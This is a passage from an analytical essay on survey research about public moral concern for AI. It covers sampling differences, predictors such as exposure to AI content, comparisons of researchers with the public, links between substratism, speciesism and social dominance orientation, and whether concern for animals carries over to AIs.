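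A general tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain the pattern. If people had become less agreeable, agreement with bans, subservience and possible harm should have fallen too, but it rose.

Survey results can depend as much on the source of the sample as on the year. In 2024, the researchers also gave the survey to 1,510 US adults from Prolific, the website that supplied most of the participants in experiments on AI and moral concern. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report that the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the items, even though the researchers had used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Average moral concern for the various kinds of AI was 2.94 in the national sample and 2.51 in the Prolific sample. This gap is about four times the increase in concern for digital brains from 2021 to 2023.

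The Prolific participants were more liberal, less religious and more familiar with AI than the public. They were also less likely to think that sentient AIs exist (11%, compared with 17%) or to support a ban on developing them (57%, compared with 66%). Demographics and experience with AI explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern, so researchers can't make Prolific data match the public by adjusting for these factors.

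This is a reason not to treat average ratings from Prolific experiments as estimates of public opinion. It matters less for the effects those experiments measure, because even if Prolific participants start out less concerned about every AI, giving an AI emotions could still change their choices about as much as it would change anyone else's. A change in the mix of panels behind the AIMS samples could also produce an apparent trend, though the change would have to be large to create an 11-point drop.

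### Who was most concerned

Anthis and colleagues looked for predictors of moral concern in the pooled main waves from 2021 and 2023 (2,401 respondents) and in a supplementary 2023 survey (1,099 respondents). The table shows standardized coefficients for three predictors. A dash means that they did not highlight the coefficient as an effect of at least 0.10.

| Predictor | Concern for sentient AIs | Support for protections | Concern for AIs in general | Concern about language models suffering |
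|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads or watches AI content often | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Older age | – | −0.11 | – | −0.17 |
| Conservative politics | −0.12 | – | −0.11 | −0.10 |

The first two outcomes come from the main waves and the others from the supplementary survey. "AI content" includes science fiction films, news and research papers. It was the strongest predictor overall and also predicted seeing more mind in AIs (0.26) and in language models in particular (0.33).

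Men were less likely than women to support bans (−0.14 in the main waves and −0.15 in the supplementary survey) and more likely to trust AI. Gender had no association of this size with moral concern. Older people were more likely to want AIs to be subservient, and so were conservatives in the supplementary survey.

These predictors are all weaker than substratism was in the smaller 2021 study by Pauketat and Anthis, though some of the items that measured substratism nearly repeat the outcome. In the AIMS analyses, the researchers did not set out to test particular hypotheses, and they tried the same predictors on many outcomes.

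In the 2021 wave of AIMS, Pauketat and colleagues found more moral concern for AI among people who believed that technology can have a spirit, who tended to anthropomorphize technology and who scored low on substratism. A vegan diet was among the strongest demographic predictors.

Unexpectedly, respondents who said that most people important to them think AIs cannot have feelings showed more moral concern for AIs. In Pauketat and Anthis's study, by contrast, people surrounded by human-centered norms excluded AIs more. The AIMS researchers measured these norms with a single question and declined to interpret the result. Perhaps people who care about AIs are more likely to notice that their friends disagree.

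### AI researchers and the public

Moral concern might also depend on how much a person knows about AI. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked the same questions of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and a representative sample of 825 US adults. They asked about "subjective experience," which they defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions as well as feelings such as pain. This definition is broader than the AIMS survey's definition of sentience because it includes a machine that sees colors but feels neither pleasure nor pain.

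The table shows some results from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, published in 2025. The first four rows are median probability estimates, and the others are percentages of people who agreed.

| | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has subjective experience now (2024) | 1% | 5% |
| AI will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| AI will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| AI will never have it | 10% | 25% |
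| Such AIs should have access to energy, updates and self-development | 35% | 49% |
| Developers should never build such AIs | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate such AIs now | 41% | 66% |
| Such AIs are more dangerous to humanity than others | 46% | 59% |

Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference in when experts and the public expect AI to have subjective experience, although the public was more inclined to think it never will. Both groups were split on whether the welfare of such AIs should be protected for its own sake, and their views did not differ significantly. Expertise seems to make people less worried about AIs with subjective experience, but not much more or less concerned for those AIs' welfare.

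Both groups were more willing to give such AIs duties than rights. Strong majorities thought these AIs should be held accountable for their actions and treat others well, but far fewer supported letting them vote or become citizens. Support for protecting the AIs' welfare was closer to support for protecting businesses than for protecting animals.

Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books, but most researchers did not think so for any of the tasks on the list. If the public held firmly to its view, people should attribute more experience to AIs as AIs get better at writing books. The AIMS ratings stayed flat, which suggests that people tend to conclude instead that the task didn't require experience, or that the AI isn't really doing it.

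In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public agreed that governments should ban AIs with subjective experience, and 41% disagreed. In the AIMS survey later that year, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The answer format explains part of the difference. AIMS respondents who had an opinion had to agree or disagree, while Dreksler and colleagues offered a neutral option. Leaving out everyone who neither agreed nor disagreed raises their 31% to 43%, which is still 23 points below the AIMS figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from the word "sentient," which the AIMS researchers defined with happiness and suffering as examples, and some from the many other AIMS questions about harm and mistreatment. Because surveys can differ this much, changes within the AIMS series are more informative than any single percentage.

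### Whether contact with AI breeds dislike

The subheading of Gault's article says that the more people interact with AI, "the more they dislike it." AI use has grown enormously since 2021 while attitudes have soured, which makes the claim sound plausible but doesn't show that the heaviest users dislike AI the most.

Among individuals, though, more exposure to AI mostly went with more moral concern. In the 2021 study by Pauketat and Anthis, people who interacted with AI more often were less inclined to exclude AIs from moral concern (β = −0.19). In the AIMS data, the people who read and watched the most AI content showed the most moral concern for AIs. Anthis and colleagues left frequency of interaction out of that analysis because it correlated with exposure to AI content (about 0.56), so the result is only indirect evidence about interaction. In the supplementary survey, people who saw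 more AI content also felt less threatened by AI (−0.15).

The association in these figures, which are from 2021 and 2023, had not reversed by late 2024. When Pauketat and colleagues compared the national sample with the Prolific one, people with more exposure to AI still tended to show more moral concern. But the Prolific participants as a group had much more exposure than the national sample and showed less concern. Because groups differ in other ways, comparing them can give the opposite result from comparing individuals within them. The same applies to comparing 2021 with 2026.

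Respect for sentient AIs could fall as contact with AI rises, even if frequent users remain more sympathetic than other people. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of people used AI often in 2021, and that 85% of them and 72.5% of everyone else thought sentient AIs deserved respect, or 75% overall. By 2026, 60% use AI often, and agreement has fallen to 70% among frequent users and 55% among everyone else, or 64% overall. Contact has tripled and respect has fallen by 11 points, as in the real surveys.

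In this example, events that reached everybody could have caused the fall within each group. Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of Sentience Institute, told Gault that AI is no longer just science fiction to people, and mentioned job losses, data centers and "slop," meaning low-quality AI output. People can resent all of these without ever using a chatbot. In late 2024, only 29% of the national sample said they had ever had a conversation with a robot or AI, and 48% reported none of the experiences on the researchers' list, which included talking with friends about AI. Much of what people thought about AI must still have been second-hand.

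These associations don't show that contact makes people kinder to AIs, because people who already like AI probably use it more. The kind of contact may also matter, and the AIMS question about how often people interact with AI doesn't distinguish choosing to talk to a companion chatbot from having to argue with an automated customer service agent. There is a hint of such differences in the 2024 comparison, where people with more exposure to AI felt less threatened by it, but people who had had more of the listed experiences, such as seeing someone abuse a robot or reading a book about AI ethics, felt more threatened.

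Every wave includes the question about interaction, so researchers could compare how much moral concern has fallen among people who use AI often and people who rarely do. If using AI makes people dislike it, frequent users should no longer be more sympathetic than others by 2026. If they still are, public opinion has probably soured more because of what people hear about AI than because of using it. Anthis expects a growing divide between people who care for AIs and people who flatly oppose them. This divide would not be visible in the averages, but answers would move toward both ends of the scale.

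## Whether bias against AI belongs with racism and speciesism

If Americans are splitting into people who care about AIs and people who oppose them, the opponents might be the same people who look down on other human groups. People who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others, which psychologists call generalized prejudice. Someone who scores high on racism, for example, will probably score above average on sexism. Gordon Allport described this pattern in 1954, and in later research a single factor explained 50% to 60% of the variance in different forms of prejudice (Caviola, Everett and Faber, 2019, *The Moral Standing of Animals*).

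The usual explanation for why the same people tend to look down on immigrants, women and gay people is social dominance orientation (SDO), the preference for societies in which some groups stand above others. People high in SDO agree with statements such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups." On this account, they want a hierarchy and care little how society defines the groups in it. A rival explanation is right-wing authoritarianism, which combines submission to authority, attachment to convention and hostility toward people who defy either.

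If social dominance orientation (SDO) is this general, it should predict bias against AIs. Few groups seem more likely than AIs to be placed at the bottom of a hierarchy, since many Americans want AIs to be subservient to humans.

### Speciesism and other prejudices

Psychologists had some reason to expect the pattern to extend beyond humans, because it extends to animals. Caviola and colleagues developed a six-item scale of speciesism with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Scores were very stable, correlating at 0.88 when 333 people answered the questions again four weeks later. The researchers then gave the scale to 242 other Americans, along with established measures of prejudice and ideology. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with speciesism, before and after controlling for SDO.

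| Measure | Correlation with speciesism | Controlling for SDO |
|---|---|---|
| SDO | 0.42 | – |
| Sexism | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Racism | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Conservatism | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Homophobia | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 | −0.31 |

People who were more speciesist were also more racist, sexist and, to a lesser extent, homophobic. Controlling for social dominance orientation (SDO) removed nearly all of the link between speciesism and racism. Caviola and colleagues take this as support for the view that a general preference for hierarchy drives both prejudices.

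That result is less impressive than it looks. For the correlation to fall from 0.32 to 0.01, SDO and racism must have correlated at roughly 0.75 in this sample, or about 0.90 after correction for measurement error. The two questionnaires were therefore measuring nearly the same thing, and controlling for SDO left little variation in racism scores that could correlate with anything else. SDO also doesn't fully explain speciesism, which was still linked to sexism and low empathy after controlling for SDO.

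Dhont, Hodson and Leite provide stronger evidence in *Common Ideological Roots of Speciesism and Generalized Ethnic Prejudice*. They surveyed 118 Belgian students, 198 people in the United Kingdom and 573 white Americans, measuring speciesism with questions about practices such as hunting, factory farming and animal testing. Social dominance orientation (SDO) correlated less strongly with ethnic prejudice in these samples (0.42 to 0.56), so controlling for it was a fairer test.

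If social dominance orientation (SDO) is the only reason that ethnic prejudice and speciesism are correlated, their correlation should equal the product of their correlations with SDO. In the British sample, SDO correlated at 0.53 with ethnic prejudice and 0.37 with speciesism, which predicts a correlation of 0.20. The actual correlation was 0.19. The predicted and actual correlations were further apart in the United States (0.17 and 0.21) and Belgium (0.22 and 0.32). Combining these samples with an earlier Canadian one, Dhont and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between ethnic prejudice and speciesism, which fell to 0.05 when they controlled for SDO.

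They also found that ethnic prejudice did not explain the link between SDO and speciesism, which was still between 0.28 and 0.35 after they controlled for that prejudice. Right-wing authoritarianism did not explain the link either, and neither did political conservatism in the American sample. *Social dominance orientation predicts lower moral condemnation of causing harm* extended the idea to moral judgments of harm to animals in two more studies.

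All of this is correlational, and SDO explains only about 18% of the variance in speciesism. In one study, Caviola and colleagues let 99 students choose whether to give feedback to a charity seeking legal rights for chimpanzees or to one that shelters homeless people. Those who chose the chimpanzee charity were less speciesist than the others but higher in SDO (2.72 compared with 2.14). Homeless people are also a low-status group, so students high in SDO may have preferred the chimpanzees. On the whole, though, speciesism seems to belong with the prejudices against humans.

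### The same questions about machines

The 2021 survey by Pauketat and Anthis allows an unusually close comparison because its substratism items closely followed the speciesism scale. Pauketat and Anthis expected social dominance orientation (SDO) to predict less moral concern for AIs. But SDO correlated with substratism at only 0.16 (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.27), compared with 0.42 for speciesism (about 0.31 to 0.52). The intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

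SDO also did not predict any of the three main outcomes. Its standardized coefficient was −0.10 for the mind people expected future AIs to have, −0.02 for moral expansiveness and 0.02 for moral exclusion of AIs. The margin of error for moral exclusion runs from about −0.12 to 0.17, which rules out a link close in size to the one between SDO and speciesism. Substratism can't have hidden an effect of SDO, because SDO entered the model two steps earlier. Political views entered before SDO and may have absorbed some of its effect, but in the American study by Dhont and colleagues, SDO still predicted speciesism when they controlled for political views.

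Measurement error explains little of the low correlation (0.16) between SDO and substratism. Both scales were fairly reliable (alpha was 0.84 for SDO and 0.89 for substratism), and correcting for measurement error raises the correlation only to 0.19, less than half the uncorrected figure for speciesism.

Another possibility is that participants' SDO scores were too similar for SDO to predict much. Their average was only 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 7, but a correlation depends on how much scores vary, not on how low the average is. The table compares this sample with the three in which SDO predicted speciesism.

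| Sample | Average SDO | Standard deviation of SDO | Bias measured | Correlation with SDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 2.98 | 0.95 | Speciesism | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 2.40 | 0.98 | Speciesism | 0.37 |
| United States | 2.41 | 1.41 | Speciesism | 0.40 |
| United States, 2021 survey | 2.26 | 1.27 | Substratism | 0.16 |

SDO varied less among the Belgian and British participants than among those in the 2021 survey, but it predicted speciesism more than twice as strongly. SDO varied slightly more in the other American sample. If it had varied that much in the 2021 sample, the correlation there would have been about 0.18 instead of 0.16, or 0.20 after also correcting for measurement error.

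The standard deviation of SDO would have to be about 3.6 for the correlation to rise from 0.16 to 0.42, according to the standard formula for how a correlation changes with the spread of a trait. On a scale from 1 to 7, the standard deviation can't exceed 3, even if half the people choose each extreme. A restricted range therefore can't be the main explanation.

A better reason to be wary of the 2021 results is that SDO didn't predict answers to the moral expansiveness questions either. Most of those questions were about people, animals or plants, including a refugee and a chicken, and people who want some groups to dominate others should care less about both. Perhaps the four SDO questions worked badly in this sample for a reason that neither alpha nor the standard deviation would reveal.

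*Substratism*, which introduced the newer, eight-item scale, reports that scores on this scale were "weakly correlated or uncorrelated with other prejudices and their underlying causes." This agrees with the 2021 survey, which used the older six-item scale. The paper concludes that substratism has some psychological explanations that other prejudices don't share.

Given the 2021 figure, substratism should also have hardly any link with racism. Suppose that SDO is the only thing connecting the two, and that it correlates with racism at about 0.50. Racism and substratism would then correlate at 0.50 × 0.16, or 0.08. A study would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. A null result in an ordinary sample would therefore rule out a large overlap between the two biases, but not a small one.

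### Robots as an outgroup

Some researchers think that people respond to robots much as they respond to human outgroups, the groups they don't belong to. Eric Vanman and Arvid Kappas argued in 2019 that people will come to see robots as an outgroup and develop prejudices against them. This idea was partly why Pauketat and Anthis expected findings about human groups to carry over to AIs.

People do seem to apply group psychology to robots. *Our Robots, Our Team* (Fraune, 2020) reports an experiment in which 81 students competed at guessing prices, in teams of two humans and two robots. Some had humanoid robots that spoke English, while others had wheeled iRobots that only beeped. After each round, a player on the winning team assigned a blast of noise to every player and could not give any two the same volume. The participants were told that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots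 as for humans.

The students treated humans better than robots overall, but whether someone was on their team mattered more than whether they were human. They favored robot teammates over human opponents, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ranking that puts anything made of silicon below any human. This result also fits Fraune's account of soldiers who grew attached to bomb-disposal robots and hesitated to send them into danger.

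However, students may have spared robot teammates for reasons other than moral concern. They may have wanted to reward their side or punish the other, and they may not have believed that noise bothers a beeping iRobot. The experiment also doesn't show whether the students who were hardest on robots were more racist than the rest. People can favor almost any team they belong to, including one they have just joined, without having a general preference for hierarchy.

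Robots may even reduce prejudice among humans. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, propose that thinking about robot workers makes differences of race and religion seem less important and what all humans share more obvious. They call this sense of a common human identity "panhumanism." Six studies with a total of 3,312 participants supported the idea. In a newspaper commentary, *Why having robot co-workers might make you less prejudiced*, the researchers compare the effect to the film *Independence Day*, in which humans unite against invading aliens.

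The effect probably depends on how people think about automation. According to the Institute for the Future of Work's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, the researchers also found high levels of prejudice in the countries that were automating fastest. They suggest that workers resent the people competing with them when automation is abstract and removes jobs slowly, with no obvious cause, but can unite against robots when they can picture one taking a human's place. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* also warns that AI could replace millions of jobs and so worsen tensions between native-born workers and immigrants.

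The findings on panhumanism are compatible with the weak correlations and may help explain them. An experiment can show that thinking about robots makes people in general feel closer to other humans, but a correlation depends on which people are most biased against machines. If some people limit their moral concern to their own ethnic group and others limit it to humanity, both groups may exclude robots, but only the first will score high on racism. The second group's egalitarian views may even lead it to exclude machines, if it believes people deserve equal treatment because they are all human.

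### What kind of bias substratism is

Substratism resembles speciesism in form, since both give a being less moral worth because of its category. De Freitas and colleagues stress this resemblance by calling the bias they studied "anti-robot speciesism." But they trace the bias to a belief about what a being is made of, which leads people to accept that a biological organism is conscious when it claims to be, but not a silicon robot. In two more experiments, the bias persisted when the robots did purely mechanical work away from customers, and when participants were reminded of advantages such as a robot's superior memory.

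A belief about which materials can support a mind has no obvious connection with wanting some groups to dominate others. An egalitarian can think that a robot has no inner life, and so there is no one to treat as an inferior. Such people would score high on substratism and low on social dominance orientation (SDO), and a fair number of them would weaken the correlation between the two.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the substratism scale measures two unrelated things: doubt that machines can feel, which is unrelated to SDO, and devaluation of machines, which correlates with SDO at 0.42, as speciesism does. If each accounted for half of the variance in scores, substratism would correlate with SDO at about 0.30. For the correlation to be only 0.16, devaluation would have to account for about 15% of the variance. So either people devalue machines mostly for reasons other than a preference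 for hierarchy, or the scale mostly measures doubt about machine minds, in which case a small part of substratism might still belong with racism.

Caviola and colleagues showed that doubt about animals' minds did not fully explain why people favored humans over animals. They asked 140 people to divide 100 points between a charity for chimpanzees and one for humans with severe mental disabilities, and later made a real donation of $100 based on the answers. The charity for humans got 72 points on average, although participants rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent and about equally able to suffer. Speciesism predicted how people divided the points even when the researchers controlled for these ratings, SDO and empathy.

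SDO may be linked to bias against animals in particular because racists have long compared the people they despise to apes and rats. Dhont and colleagues suggest that people high in SDO might resist raising animals' status partly because it would also raise the status of human groups they liken to animals. In earlier experiments they cite, stressing how similar animals are to humans reduced prejudice against immigrants. Bigots less often compare minorities to computers, so raising the status of AIs would not threaten the human hierarchy in the same way. If this is right, an essay on how much machines resemble humans might make readers kinder to machines but should do little to reduce their prejudice against immigrants.

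None of this settles whether substratism is unjustified. Caviola and colleagues say that a psychological link between speciesism and other prejudices would strengthen the philosophical case for treating speciesism as a prejudice. By that reasoning, the weak correlations count slightly against calling substratism a prejudice. But correlations are weak evidence either way, because a bias that everyone shared equally would correlate with nothing, however wrong it was, and a belief that is popular with racists could still be true.

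The correlations matter more for anyone who wants to change these attitudes. Dhont and colleagues hope that reducing SDO, for example through contact with members of other groups, would reduce both ethnic prejudice and speciesism. Reducing SDO would probably have little effect on substratism. Even if SDO causing substratism explained the whole correlation of 0.16, lowering a person's SDO by one standard deviation would reduce their substratism by only about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. The same calculation for speciesism gives about half a point.

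## Whether concern for animals carries over to AI

Speciesism and bias against machines seem to have partly different roots, but concern for animals might still carry over to AIs. If it does, anyone who persuades people to care about chickens may also be helping future machines that can feel. At least three different claims go by this description:

- People who care more about animals than others do also care more about AIs.
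- A society's average concern for animals and its average concern for AIs rise and fall together.
- Raising somebody's concern for animals raises their concern for AIs, or the other way around.

Researchers can test the claim about individuals by asking the same people once about both animals and AI. To test the claim about averages, they need to ask the same questions in several years. To test the claim about raising concern, they need an experiment that changes how much people care about one group and then measures how much they care about the other.

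Any of these can be true without the others. Animal lovers might be kinder to AIs than other people are, but a frightening AI accident could still lower everyone's concern for AIs without changing their concern for animals. And if animal lovers care about AIs only because they are generally warm-hearted, a campaign against factory farming might not make anyone kinder to AIs.

### Diet as a sign of concern for animals

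In their 2021 survey, Pauketat and Anthis asked 283 participants about their diets and divided them into meat eaters and people who restrict animal products. The table shows how the two groups differed, controlling for other demographics such as age and politics. A plus sign means that people with restricted diets scored higher.

| Outcome | Scale | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
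| Mind seen in future AIs | 0 to 100 | +4.9 | −2.2 to 12.0 |
| Moral expansiveness | 0 to 36 | +0.9 | −0.6 to 2.5 |
| Moral exclusion of AIs | 1 to 7 | −0.2 | −0.7 to 0.3 |

Diet did not significantly predict any of these outcomes, but all three differences were in the direction of greater concern. The intervals are wide, so the true difference in moral exclusion could be as large as 0.7 points, or about 40% of a standard deviation.

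The intervals are wide partly because few participants restricted their diets (roughly one in six, judging by the published coefficients). Some of them may avoid meat for health or religious reasons rather than out of concern for animals. Diet also did not predict moral expansiveness, but only two of the 12 entities in that measure were a chimpanzee and a chicken. If everyone with a restricted diet had placed both animals one circle closer than meat eaters did, their total would have been 2 points higher, and the survey can't rule out that difference.

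Diet was the best predictor of donations, which went mainly to animal charities. This suggests that diet reflected some real concern for animals, so diet's weak link with attitudes toward AIs is a little more informative.

Pauketat and Anthis nevertheless see a hint of carry-over in the donations. People who gave more also showed slightly more concern for AIs on three of the other measures. But general generosity would produce the same pattern, since people who give money readily may also readily agree that robots deserve fair treatment, whether or not they care much about animals.

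The survey's four-item measure of human-centered norms, which predicted moral exclusion, included items on whether most people important to the participant eat meat and whether those people think AIs cannot have feelings. Answers to the four items were only loosely related (alpha was 0.55), so the meat-eating item may not have contributed to the result.

### The same questions about animals and AIs

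The nationally representative AIMS survey measured concern for animals more directly. In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues asked people whether animals "deserve to be included in the moral circle" and whether their welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world, then asked the same two questions about the environment and about AIs. People who were more concerned about animals also tended to be more concerned about sentient AIs. This is the best evidence that the same people care about both.

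Some of the correlation may come from people who tend to agree with any statement, especially since the wording was the same. On the other hand, the researchers counted "no opinion" as a neutral answer. About 17% of answers on the treatment of sentient AIs were "no opinion", compared with 4% of answers about animals, and this probably weakened the correlation.

People who cared more about the environment also tended to care more about AIs. Rivers can't feel anything, so this pattern is unlikely to come only from a principle of caring about whatever can suffer. A general readiness to grant moral concern would explain it better. A more revealing test would compare people who care equally about the environment and check whether those who care more about animals still care more about AIs. The AIMS data are public, so anyone could run this test.

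A vegan diet also predicted more moral concern for AIs in the AIMS survey, although restricted diets did not in the smaller survey. But the AIMS result may depend on very few people. Pauketat and colleagues found that 0.5% of the national sample was vegan in the 2024 wave. If the share was the same in 2021, about six of the 1,232 respondents were vegan.

The wording could also explain the difference. Most of the AIMS questions about how to treat AIs specified sentient ones, while the exclusion questions in the smaller survey were about "artificial beings" and did not mention feelings. A vegan who cares about anything that can suffer has a reason to protect a sentient AI, but not an AI that can't suffer, such as a spam filter.

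On average, Americans cared much more about animals and the environment than about AIs. Whether a question was about animals, the environment or AIs accounted for 24% of the variation in answers about the moral circle and 34% in answers about welfare. The gaps were about as large when Pauketat and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023.

These gaps aren't evidence against a link between a person's concern for animals and their concern for AI. If every student in a class scored exactly 30 points lower in French than in English, the two sets of scores would still correlate perfectly. Similarly, people rated harm to a chimpanzee as much worse than harm to a digital human, and put one biological pig ahead of about 1,000 digital ones, but those results describe the average participant. The people who care most about animals may still have shown the most concern for the digital beings.

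Interest in the moral status of AI doesn't seem to bring much attention to animals among people who write about AI ethics. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarizes a paper that searched the field's literature for attention to nonhumans. The paper found none in 38 of the 44 chapters of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, or in 13 of the 17 chapters of another anthology. All the dedicated attention to nonhumans in the remaining chapters went to AI. But these books are about AI, so their contributors may still care a great deal about animals.

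### Strangers, chickens and apple trees

The factor analysis in the 2021 survey is another way to check whether concern for animals and concern for AIs share an underlying factor. A loading shows how closely the answers about an entity follow a factor, with 0 meaning not at all. The table gives the loadings for nine of the 12 entities on three of the six factors. Pauketat and Anthis treated loadings of at least 0.35 as meaningful.

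| Entity | Comfortable expansion | Novel expansion | Practical consideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person of a different religion | 0.78 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Refugee | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Chicken | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Murderer | 0.43 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Apple tree | 0.28 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Coral reef | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| AI | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Robot | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

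Concern for chimpanzees and chickens grouped with concern for human strangers, including murderers. Concern for robots and AIs grouped weakly with concern for apple trees, and about as weakly with practical consideration, the set of questions about rights and fairness for AIs.

The robot grouped with an apple tree, which suggests that many people see both simply as strange candidates for moral concern. If people extended concern to whatever can feel, one might expect the robot to group with the chicken if they think robots feel, and otherwise with nothing in particular. Some of the grouping could also be a statistical artifact, because questions that most people score low tend to cluster even when they have little in common. But people often have little moral concern for chickens too, and chickens still grouped with the strangers.

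The method Pauketat and Anthis used allows separate factors to be correlated. Even if the six factors were uncorrelated, the loadings would imply a correlation of about 0.19 between where people place a chimpanzee and where they place a robot, compared with 0.38 for a chimpanzee and a refugee. The factor analysis is therefore compatible with the AIMS result. The same people may tend to include both animals and machines, but concern for a chimpanzee seems to be a better predictor of concern for refugees than of concern for robots.

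### Whether the averages move together

Since 2021, the share of Americans who say that sentient AIs deserve respect has fallen by 11 percentage points. If average concern for animals and AIs moves together, concern for animals should have fallen too. The AIMS survey can test this because it includes questions about animals. The significant changes that Pauketat and colleagues highlight between 2021 and 2023 don't include any in concern for real animals, but most measures of concern for AIs hadn't changed significantly by then either.

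Even a complete comparison would leave a lot of doubt. With only five waves, a correlation between the two averages would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Two averages that both fell steadily would easily pass this threshold, even if they fell for unrelated reasons. But if concern for animals had held steady while concern for AIs fell, that would be fairly good evidence that the two averages can move separately.

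People who expect society's concern to spread often have a much longer period in mind. In a review for Sentience Institute, Manoli and Pauketat cite research finding that some antislavery activists were among the first animal rights activists. They seem to have carried a moral commitment from one group to another. But a small number of activists can do this without the public following them, and these activists extended their concern from humans to animals. Extending it from animals to machines might be harder, because most people in the nineteenth century already accepted that animals feel pain, while people today may need to be convinced that a machine can feel anything.

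### Experiments on animals and artificial beings

The two experiments in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities* (Ladak, Wilks and Anthis, 2023) come closest to testing whether raising concern for animals also raises it for AI, or the reverse. One is the experiment on the emulation (a software copy of a brain) that worked in a factory. In the other, 271 people read about the life and slaughter of a pig on a crowded farm. Both compared people who imagined how the emulation or pig felt with people who stayed objective and people who got no instructions.

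Neither experiment raised concern for its own subject. Concern for farmed pigs averaged 5.12 out of 7 among people who imagined the pig's feelings, 4.93 among those who stayed objective and 4.72 among those with no instructions, but these differences were not significant. For emulations, the averages were 3.95, 4.04 and 4.05. Because the pig experiment didn't raise concern for pigs, it can't show whether such an increase would spread to AIs.

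The questions weren't designed to detect this kind of transfer either. The pig experiment didn't measure attitudes toward AIs. Participants in the emulation experiment did answer questions about farmed pigs and dogs, but Ladak and colleagues averaged these answers with answers about family, other people, trees and rocks.

They did find indirect effects. Compared with people who stayed objective, those who imagined the pig's or the emulation's feelings felt more empathy for it and more connected to it, and people who felt this way tended to show more moral concern. The researchers controlled for concern for the other groups to see whether these effects were part of a general rise in concern. In the pig experiment, the effects shrank by about a third, which suggests that some of the added concern was general. In the emulation experiment, they hardly changed, so any added concern seems to have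 been limited to artificial beings.

This is weak evidence that concern for AIs doesn't spread to animals. A small rise in concern for pigs could easily be hidden in an average that includes rocks. Participants also found the emulation story much less believable than the pig story (2.51 against 4.32 out of 5), which may have limited its effect on attitudes. Because an emulation is a copy of a human mind, participants who felt for it may have been responding to something like a person, which would give them no new reason to care about pigs.

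Both experiments were also too small to detect a realistic amount of transfer. Suppose that a story raises concern for pigs by 0.2 standard deviations, that concern for pigs and concern for AIs have a correlation of 0.30, and that the whole correlation exists because concern for pigs causes concern for AIs. The story would then raise concern for AIs by 0.06 standard deviations. An experiment would need about 8,700 people, split equally into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. With about 90 people per group, as in these experiments, the effect would have to be around 0.42 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected.

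The data can still be used to test the claim about individuals, because each participant in the emulation experiment rated their concern for both emulations and farmed pigs. Ladak and colleagues have published the data, so calculating the correlation between the two ratings would take a few minutes.

They also noticed that, in three of the five analyses, people who stayed objective showed more concern than their low empathy would predict. They speculate that detachment helped participants reason that neither species nor substrate should matter. If so, people might extend concern from animals to AIs by applying a principle rather than by feeling sorry for a particular victim. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

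### Moral spillover

Manoli and Pauketat use "moral spillover" to mean the transfer of moral attitudes or behavior from one setting to another. It can happen between beings, between related behaviors, or over time. Their main example of spillover from animals to machines is a 2016 study by Chernyak and Gary, in which five- and seven-year-olds with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did.

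Nobody assigned the dogs at random, so the difference may have existed before the dog arrived. Parents who are fond of animals are more likely to get a dog, and they may also raise gentler children. Practice could also explain the difference, since a child who has learned not to pull a dog's tail may treat a robot dog the same way out of habit, without believing it has feelings.

The result may also depend on how much the robot looks like a dog. Manoli and Pauketat warn that concern for a real dog might spread to a robot dog but not to a language model without a body. If people go by appearance, they could end up caring about a robot dog that feels nothing while ignoring a program that suffers.

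Other studies in the review found other kinds of spillover. People who were hugged by a robot gave more to charities for humans, and a friendly encounter with one robot, even an imagined one, improved attitudes toward robots in general. But people who felt threatened by a highly autonomous AI became more negative about all AIs. These studies make it more plausible that attitudes can spill over between animals and machines, though they don't test this.

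Even when attitudes spread, they may not change behavior. Environmental research has found that saving energy or water in one way leads people to intend to save in other ways, but they often don't act on those intentions. Someone who starts taking shorter showers may plan to use less electricity but still leave unused devices on. Manoli and Pauketat suggest that spillover would be more likely to affect behavior if people came to see themselves as caring about all sentient beings. They found no evidence that any intervention has changed moral concern for AIs in the long term.

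### Caring about animals but not machines

A person can care deeply about animals and not at all about AIs without being inconsistent, depending on why they care about animals. The table shows how three common reasons would apply to other things.

| Reason for caring about animals | Apple tree | AI that can't feel | AI that can feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can suffer | No concern | No concern | Concern |
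| They are alive | Concern | No concern | No concern |
| They seem like pets or people | No concern | Concern, if it seems like one | Concern, if it seems like one |

People who care about animals because animals can suffer will disregard today's AIs if they think AIs feel nothing. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports a scientific consensus that cows, pigs and chickens are conscious and sentient, but there is no such consensus about any machine.

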